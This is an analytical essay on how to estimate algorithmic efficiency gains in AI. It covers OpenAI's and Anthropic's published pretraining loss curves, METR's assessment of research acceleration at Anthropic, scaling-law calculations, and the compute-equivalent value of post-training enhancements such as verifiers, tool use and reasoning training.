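All three estimates depend on how much compute developers used, which most leading companies do not publish. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute data are scarcest for closed models, especially recent ones. Leaving those models out can distort a trend as much as guessing their compute. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3, performed at a similar level and plausibly used less compute, but Scher had no good compute figure for it. Grok 3 therefore became the starting point for its performance threshold, and the later fall in compute looked steeper than it would have with o1 included.

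## Loss curves and other data released by AI companies

AI companies know how much compute their models used, and they can use the same private text to test every model they have trained. Outsiders have to guess the compute and cannot run those tests. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a curve of pretraining loss, and Anthropic let METR examine a larger body of internal data. These releases suggest that progress sped up, but a loss curve alone is not enough to calculate how much efficiency improved each year.

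### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models (models before any post-training), starting with GPT-3.5. The loss was measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that was not in the models' training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

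Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the data for METR two days later. They fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, excluding an unreleased internal model, and estimated from the data where the lines met. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so its slope is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates a speedup of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

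The curve is nearly flat before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, and GPT-5.5 later roughly matched it. The newsletter concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

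Even if that is right about capability, pretraining may still have become more efficient. If GPT-5.2 reached GPT-4's loss with a tenth of the compute, then efficiency rose tenfold and OpenAI used the gain to make a cheaper model instead of a better one. The curve would look the same if efficiency had not improved.

OpenAI changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also explain part of the flat stretch. Readers worried that the published losses might not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 0.95 even though the model predicts the code equally well. If loss falls by 0.022 a year, that increase would hide about two years of progress. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

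The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of measurement, partly because developers now train models on more code, which could lower their loss on a code test without an equal improvement on other text. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and the choice of text did not change Ivanov's main result. However, Ivanov tested no closed models, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small.

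### Delayed research or faster research

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) explains the 2026 fall without assuming that OpenAI's research sped up. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the point where METR's two lines meet.

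On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that had accumulated in the meantime for one or more larger runs. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which leaves time for another large run of three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

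If gw is right, 0.156 a year is the wrong rate to project forward, because it attributes two years of research to a few months. Loss fell by 0.23 in the about four years between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the 0.76 model in 2026, or roughly 0.06 a year. A slowdown followed by a catch-up could produce that average without any change in the underlying pace of research.

The main difficulty for gw's account is that OpenAI's pretraining troubles can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. But the change at Anthropic was less clear than the one at OpenAI. METR suggested in an update to its analysis that this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

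Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens before they answer. A company could raise its benchmark scores for years by improving this skill, even if its loss barely moved. Techkoll reports that the researchers think the balance between lowering loss and improving this skill has varied over time at OpenAI. They offer this only as a possible explanation, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

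### From a loss curve to an efficiency rate

Turning two points on a loss curve into an efficiency gain requires three more numbers: the growth in training compute between the two models, the irreducible loss $E$ and the scaling exponent $\kappa$. Suppose the older model reached loss $L_0$ with compute $C_0$ and the newer one reached $L_1$ with compute $C_1$. By the simple scaling law, the older recipe would have needed

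$$C_0 \left(\frac{L_0 - E}{L_1 - E}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

to reach the newer loss. Dividing by the compute that the newer model actually used gives the efficiency gain:

$$G = \frac{C_0}{C_1}\left(\frac{L_0 - E}{L_1 - E}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80 in a year while its training compute grows fivefold. If $E = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.10$, the reducible loss falls from 0.40 to 0.30, and the old recipe would have needed $(0.40/0.30)^{10}$, or about 18, times as much compute as before. The company used only 5 times as much, so the efficiency gain is about 3.6x. The table shows the efficiency gain that the same fall in loss implies under other assumptions.

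| Irreducible loss | Exponent | Growth in training compute | Growth the old recipe would have needed | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 5x | 18x | 3.6x |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 5x | 6.2x | 1.2x |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 5x | 58x | 12x |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 5x | 6.8x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 20x | 18x | 0.9x |

Modest changes to $E$ move the estimate from almost no progress to 12x a year. In the last row, the company's whole improvement came from compute, and its recipe got slightly worse. This is a version of gw's compute overhang. A company that finally uses hardware it has been accumulating will show a steep fall in loss, whether or not its algorithms have improved.

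The same fall in loss also takes a larger increase in compute the closer the loss is to $E$. With $E = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.10$, reducing the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 takes 18 times as much compute, but reducing it from 0.80 to 0.70 takes 58 times as much. A straight line on OpenAI's chart would therefore mean that effective compute was growing faster and faster.

For the same reason, a sevenfold change in slope does not mean a sevenfold change in efficiency. With these invented constants and a starting loss of 0.90, effective compute must grow 1.8x for the loss to fall by 0.022 in one year, and about 140x for it to fall by 0.156. The second increase is nearly nine times as large on a logarithmic scale. How much of the growth comes from efficiency depends on how much the company's physical compute grew.

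GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, as do GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Comparing the models within each pair would avoid most of these difficulties. When two models have the same loss, the term in brackets equals 1, so $E$ and $\kappa$ drop out and the gain is just $C_0/C_1$. With the training compute of those four models, anyone could calculate two efficiency gains, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against date instead. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the data but wished the plot had training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

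### Anthropic's curve and the $10^{26}$ figure

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. The two charts don't show which company is ahead, because the companies measured loss on different text and may use different tokenizers. To compare the losses, both companies would have to test their models on the same text and divide the total loss by a count that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters.

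Kaplan values loss as a research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning raised the ECI scores of Anthropic's models considerably and hardly changed their loss. An efficiency rate calculated from loss would leave out that gain, even with exact values for $E$, $\kappa$ and compute.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. This is hard to reconcile with the finding in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. The paper's data end in March 2025, so the two claims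 cover different periods. They may also divide the credit differently, because when an algorithm works better at larger scales, part of the gain depends on both the algorithm and the compute and can be attributed to either.

Kaplan has seen the compute figures and outside researchers have not, so the statement deserves weight. But it covers only one company's models, and the research behind a small final run may still have used a lot of compute. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

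In the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was worth about 4x a year, a halving time of six months. That is between the 3x that people usually quote from Ho and colleagues and the 6x estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Amodei gave no data for his guess, but he could see the results of many training runs that outsiders could not.

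### What overestimated compute does to outside estimates

Researchers who study closed models generally have to use the public compute estimates that Kaplan considers too high. Overestimating compute could make their efficiency rates too high or too low, depending on the method and on which models are affected.

*Rosetta Stone* takes the effect of compute on ability, $k$, from open models and attributes to software any growth in ability that compute does not explain. If a model's compute figure is $h$ times too large, this method attributes $k \ln h$ too much ability to compute and the same amount too little to software. When the error affects only the newest models in an estimate that spans $T$ years, the estimated yearly gain is too low by a factor of $h^{1/T}$. Suppose a two-year estimate gives 6x a year and assumes that the newest models used $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If they really used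 $10^{26}$, the true gain is $6 \times 4^{1/2}$, or 12x a year. If the oldest models' figures were also four times too large, the errors would cancel and the true gain would be 6x a year.

Other methods estimate the effects of compute and date together from the same models, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for image classifiers. There the direction depends on the pattern of the errors:

- If overestimates grow steadily over time, compute seems to have grown faster than it did. The regression keeps the right value of $k$ but gives date too small a coefficient, so the efficiency rate is too low.
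- If the errors vary at random between models, they blur the relation between compute and capability. The regression then underestimates $k$ and gives date some of the credit that belongs to compute, so the rate is too high.
- If outsiders guess a model's compute from how capable it is, the rate is too low. In the extreme case, they read the compute off an old scaling curve. Their figure is then effective compute rather than physical compute, and the regression finds no algorithmic progress at all, because the compute figure already contains it.

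The last pattern is the most worrying for closed models, because outsiders may be unable to tell a very efficient model from a very large one.

Estimates of catch-up progress, such as MIRI's, track the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. Overestimating the compute of the first model to reach a score exaggerates the later fall, so the estimated rate of progress is too high. If the overestimate is for a later model, it understates the fall or hides a record, which makes the rate too low. Overestimates for the 2026 Claude models could cause both errors, because some of them would reach older scores after other models had, while those that advanced the frontier would be the first to reach new scores.

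The published *Rosetta Stone* and MIRI estimates use data from 2025 and earlier, so Kaplan's figures don't directly correct them. But anyone who extends those estimates into 2026 using public compute figures for Claude will probably underestimate efficiency progress at the frontier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to look for an acceleration. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

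METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1x to 2.9x. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had become around twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

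When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4x. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, the old trend was a poor baseline for judging later results.

The estimate also depends on models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised the figure from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. If only public models are counted, one could argue that capability jumped once, when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, and otherwise improved at the same pace as before.

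dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph to test this. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well, and delaying the change of slope by ten weeks gave 1.69x. METR had argued against a jump alone, but the data don't clearly distinguish a doubled slope from a jump with a smaller acceleration. dprkay also raised the possibility that the pattern is noise, given the very wide error bars.

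METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, efficiency must have sped up by more than capability did. Suppose that before October 2025 Anthropic's compute grew 4x a year and its efficiency also grew 4x a year, as Amodei guessed. On a logarithmic scale, each contributed half of the progress. If total progress then becomes 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at its old pace, efficiency has to contribute $1.9 - 0.5 = 1.4$ times the old total, up from 0.5. That is 2.8 times its earlier contribution, so the yearly efficiency gain rises from 4x to $4^{2.8}$, or about 49x.

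With the 1.4x figure, the same calculation gives 12x a year, and METR's full range of 1.1x to 2.9x gives 5x to nearly 800x. The high figures are hard to believe. They hold only if a point on the index is always worth the same amount of compute and extra pretraining could replace whatever Anthropic gained from reinforcement learning. Neither is a safe assumption, so METR's result supports the claim that capability grew faster much better than it supports any particular efficiency rate.

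Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

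### An old speedup arriving late

The most serious challenge to METR's reading comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who accepts that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast but disputes the reason (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024). The highest ECI scores began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024. nostalgebraist separated the scores by company and found that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models, which led the field for a while afterwards. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

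OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. If the two speedups had separate causes that apply to the whole industry, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it did before 2024, but it is not. nostalgebraist suggests that the late-2025 change may be large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year after it reached OpenAI. People credited OpenAI's speedup to reasoning models, and nobody credited it to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

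METR's finding about compute does not rule this out. A company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total faster, and its benchmark scores may rise as a result. Like the Chinchilla correction, this gain would come from dividing a budget better. It would also run out; dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already so high that it may be impossible to double again.

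Kaplan's comparison of loss with ECI fits this account, because it shows that reinforcement learning had a large effect on the ECI scores of Anthropic's models. The faster fall in Anthropic's loss during 2026 fits it less well. Reinforcement learning barely affects loss, so something else must have improved pretraining, although the change in the loss curve is not very clear.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, the period nostalgebraist's argument is about. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quoted favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

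## Pricing improvements made after pretraining

Pretraining loss barely reflects what developers do to a model afterwards, such as training it with reinforcement learning or teaching it to use a web browser. Researchers have measured these post-training enhancements in compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the same unit they use for new architectures. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic attempt. It found that most enhancements raised a benchmark score by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a 20-fold increase. Later estimates for reasoning models start at around 10x. These estimates apply only to particular tests, and the CEG does not count the extra compute that many enhancements use every time the model answers.

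### Five kinds of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took results from the papers that introduced each technique, and sorted the techniques into five kinds:

- Tools: a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a small, specialized dataset) to use a calculator, a search engine or a web browser.
- Prompting: the user changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding solved examples.
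- Scaffolding: a program around the model splits up a task, stores notes and passes text between several copies of the model.
- Solution choice: the model writes many candidate answers, and a rule or a second model picks one.
- Data: a developer produces more or better examples for fine-tuning.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) by comparing a small model that has the enhancement with a larger model that lacks it, preferably from the same family. If the small model scores higher, the larger model's training compute divided by the small model's is a lower bound on the CEG.

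### A verifier for mathematics problems

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues had a GPT-3 model attempt 7,500 mathematical word problems 100 times each. They then fine-tuned the model into a verifier that predicts whether a given solution is correct. On a new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions and the verifier picks the one it rates highest. With this method, a model of about 6 billion parameters outscored a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only to give correct answers.

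Both models had trained on 300 billion tokens. With $C \approx 6ND$, and with 6.7 billion parameters as the smaller model's exact size, the ratio is

$$\frac{6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11})}{6 \times (6.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{11})} = \frac{3.2 \times 10^{23}}{1.2 \times 10^{22}} \approx 26$$

The CEG is more than 26x, because the small model did better than the large one and did not just match it.

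The one-time training of the verifier took little compute. It used $7{,}500 \times 100$ solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. Answering a question with the verifier takes about 200 times the compute of generating a single answer, because the system generates 100 solutions and then runs the verifier on all 100.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues later improved the method by training the verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution, not just on whether the final answer was right. This raised the score by 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times as much pretraining compute had gained 20 points from scale alone. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

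$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times as much compute. Fine-tuning took only about 0.001% of the pretraining compute. But people had to label 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each, and the compute figure leaves out their work.

The table covers a selection of the improvements. It gives the one-off compute each requires as a share of pretraining compute, and the compute per answer as a multiple of what the model needed before.

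| Enhancement | Test | CEG | One-off cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20x | 0.1% | 1x |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Long answers to questions | over 13x | 0.01% | 1x |
| Looking up similar text | Predicting Wikipedia text | over 43x | under 3.3% | under 1.1x |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding | over 26x | none | 5x to 50x |
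| Chain-of-thought prompting | Mathematical word problems | about 9x | none | 10x |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Programming | over 10x | none | 80x |
| Verifier | Mathematical word problems | over 26x | 0.05% | 200x |
| Six techniques for AlphaCode | Programming contests | about 6x | 0.45% | under 2x |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Range of benchmarks | about 10x | 2.5% | 1x |

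The estimates of compute per answer for Toolformer and WebGPT look too low, because a model that reads search results or web pages processes more text.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and tool use

Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning so that it reasons the same way before it answers. With this prompting, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it on two sets of mathematical word problems. All PaLM models trained on 780 billion tokens, so the CEG is at least $540/62$, or about 9x. On a task of joining letters from several words, the 8-billion-parameter version with the prompting beat the largest version without it, for a CEG of more than 67x.

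These estimates are probably too high. The largest PaLM model was trained on far too little text for its size, according to the Chinchilla rule, so it gained less from its compute than it could have. That makes the prompt look more valuable by comparison.

Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate using published results from Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models were probably better trained. On seven of the eight benchmarks, the CEG was only 1.2x to 2x. The tests involved less mathematics, which may explain part of the difference. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05x because, without the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model had scored worse than the 52-billion-parameter one. The prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

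The gain from tool use, measured in pretraining compute, also varied with the test. Toolformer started as GPT-J, an open model that took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train. It was fine-tuned with another $10^{19}$ FLOP to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. It then outscored GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. On general question answering, it beat a model that took 7 times as much compute. It showed no significant improvement in translation, even with the translation system. GPT-J and GPT-3 also come from different families, so some of the 20x may not come from tool use.

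### Where these prices mislead

A very high CEG can mean that the enhancement is good, or that extra compute barely raises the score. Minerva is a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, a straight-line fit gave a CEG of 1,700x for the fine-tuning. Letting the model write many solutions and submit the most common answer raised the CEG to 1.2 million. On easier word problems, the two figures were 5x and 6x. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausible and suspected that the scores do not grow in a straight line.

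The largest gain in the table, equivalent to more than 3,900 times as much training compute, is for InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. This figure is based on how often people preferred the model's answers, which is what the reinforcement learning had optimized. The gain was more than 130x on three standard language benchmarks, and there was no gain on many others.

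Selective publication probably also raises the estimated gains. Researchers who introduce a technique have a reason to test it where it does well, and to include a larger model without it if the comparison makes the technique look good. Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest estimate they found on each benchmark. That is reasonable if the gain is the same at every scale and each comparison gives a lower bound, but it overstates the typical gain if the gain varies.

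Some enhancements only work in models above a certain size. Small models gained little from solved examples in the prompt, and small versions of Toolformer did not learn to use tools well.

The benefit of scaffolding often can't be meaningfully expressed as an equivalent increase in pretraining compute. For example, one team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it synthesize chemicals, which a language model alone cannot do however much compute its developers use for pretraining. The estimate for the LATS scaffold comes from a programming test that models can also take without scaffolding. On that test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 without it.

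As with architectures, the gains from several enhancements may not multiply. DeepMind researchers added six techniques, one at a time, to a billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, a programming model. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six steps lowered the score slightly, and two produced most of the gain. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, but few papers had reported both separate and combined gains.

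### Training compute saved, compute per answer added

A CEG can leave out a large increase in the compute needed to run a model, as it does for the verifier. Running a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ operations per token, so a 200-token answer from the 175-billion-parameter model takes $7 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP. The small model needs 1/26 as much for one answer, but the verifier method multiplies that by 200, for a total of $5.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per answer, about 8 times as much as the large model would use.

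Training the small model takes $3 \times 10^{23}$ fewer FLOP, but the extra compute per answer cancels that saving after about 650 million problems. The verifier therefore saves compute for a researcher who wants to show that a model can do something once, while a company that answers billions of questions may use less compute overall with the larger model.

*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) measured a newer set of techniques in a more controlled comparison. It fitted S-shaped curves of MMLU score against pretraining compute, then used them to estimate how much compute the plain model would have needed to match each technique. Combining three techniques (looking up relevant text, ranking the results and taking a consensus of several answers) gave a gain of at least 11x. For Meta's Llama 3.1, looking up and ranking text alone gave 3.56x. The text probably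 overlapped heavily with Llama's training data, so reusing that data would account for much of this gain.

### A price for reasoning models

Developers make a reasoning model by training an ordinary model with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's o1 was the first, and it was probably built from GPT-4o.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided this by GPT-4o's compute. The gain was about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and on the order of 10x on two mathematics tests.

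Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a competition mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond.

The method may understate the gain, because the curve credits compute with improvements that came from better pretraining algorithms.

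Reasoning helped on most of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined. About 10% showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the rest rose by more than 5 percentage points. Gains were small in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Since most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, they probably overstate how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

The estimate also assumes that reasoning training took little compute. Epoch AI thought it had most likely added less than 20% to the models' training compute. Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that the reinforcement learning for o3, o1's successor, took about as much compute as pretraining GPT-4. This guess is in terms of chip time, and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so it may have taken fewer operations than GPT-4's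 pretraining.

If reasoning training takes $r$ times as much compute as pretraining, the net gain is the CEG divided by $1 + r$. A 10x gain shrinks to 8.3x if $r$ is 0.2, and to 5x if $r$ is 1. This correction has probably become more important. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, reasoning compute grew about tenfold from o1 to o3, and at that pace it would soon have matched the total compute of the largest training runs.

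### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan's December 2026 essay offers another way to isolate what happens after pretraining, by comparing models with nearly the same pretraining loss. The table's figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
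|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Claude 3.6 is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Losses can be compared only within each company.)

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, including longer thinking. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's capabilities but no upper limit.

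GPT-4.5 also allows a rough estimate of how much extra pretraining compute would match the improvements made after pretraining. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If GPT-4o used about as much as GPT-4, then GPT-4.5's 10-point gain over GPT-4o took a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Since o1 outscored GPT-4.5, its gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to an increase of more than 10x. Extrapolating at 10 points per tenfold increase gives $10^{15.5/10}$, or about 35x, for o1 and $10^{22/10}$, or about 160x, for o3.

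A slope based on two models is weak evidence, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's compute. But the average slope in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is similar, at about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute when converted to the public index. If AECI uses the same scale, that slope would make o1's gain about 60x and o3's about 300x.

These estimates are well above Epoch AI's 9x for o1, perhaps because the index includes more tests on which reasoning helps a lot. The two methods roughly agree for Claude. The 7.6 points between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet correspond to a gain of 6x or 7x, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of about 10x for the same step.

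Ivanov used the same idea to estimate how much open-weight reasoning models improve each year, using a linear equation that predicts a model's index score from its release date and its base model's loss. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved about twice as fast, by 13.3 points a year.

A tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 9 or 10 points, so a gain of 6.9 points a year is equivalent to using 5x or 6x as much pretraining compute each year. This rate includes gains from longer thinking and from any training aimed at the benchmarks.

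### Better training or longer thinking

A reasoning model may score higher because training improved its reasoning or because it writes more before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the two effects because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI estimated each mode's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in equivalent compute and found that training and extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain were 10x, each would contribute a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2x.

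This split probably overstates the contribution of training. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning extended thinking on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. The two effects may also depend on each other, as those of the transformer and extra compute did, because a model may have to learn to use a long chain of reasoning.

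Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the gains from more reinforcement learning with the gains from more compute per answer. In benchmark data for OpenAI's reasoning models, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning typically brought the same gain as 100 times as much compute per answer. At that rate, ten times as much reinforcement learning brings the same gain as only about 3.2 times as much compute per answer.

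Ord's result is compatible with an even split for the first reasoning models. Their developers had used very little reinforcement learning before, so they could increase it by a huge factor. Such increases soon become impractical, and Ord expects most later gains from this approach to require more tokens per answer. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that companies had enough compute for about 30 times as much reinforcement learning as o3 had received. By Ord's rule, that would improve performance as much as using about 5.5 times as many tokens per answer.

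Longer thinking has diminishing returns too. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of skill, treats each thinking level of a model as a separate test-taker and places them on one ability scale. Training cannot explain differences between levels of the same model. Moving from medium to high thinking added 0.26 units of ability in logical reasoning and 0.22 in quantitative reasoning, but only 0.12 to 0.13 in world knowledge and spatial tasks. For GPT-5.4 Pro, moving from high to the highest level added 0.012 units overall, which is within the margin of error.

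### How much reinforcement learning owes to pretraining

The compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning includes the whole improvement, even if the training mostly brings out abilities that the model already had. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tested whether it does by adding to base models signals that trigger particular reasoning behaviours and a classifier that determines when to trigger them. These hybrids recovered much more of the performance of five models trained with reinforcement learning than of four distilled models. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly taught the five models when to use reasoning skills they had acquired in pretraining.

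The training can also add new abilities. In experiments with artificial reasoning problems, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found real gains only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. A gain counted as real only if it showed up even when the model had 128 attempts at each problem.

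In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to measure how the value of reinforcement learning depends on the preceding pretraining. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

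For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the final score well. This fits with Kaplan's comparisons, in which models with equal loss had received different amounts of later training. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The CEG of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the amount of pretraining, so a value measured on one base model may not apply to a stronger one.

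Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Small budgets were best used almost entirely on pretraining, because reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak pretrained model. In a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

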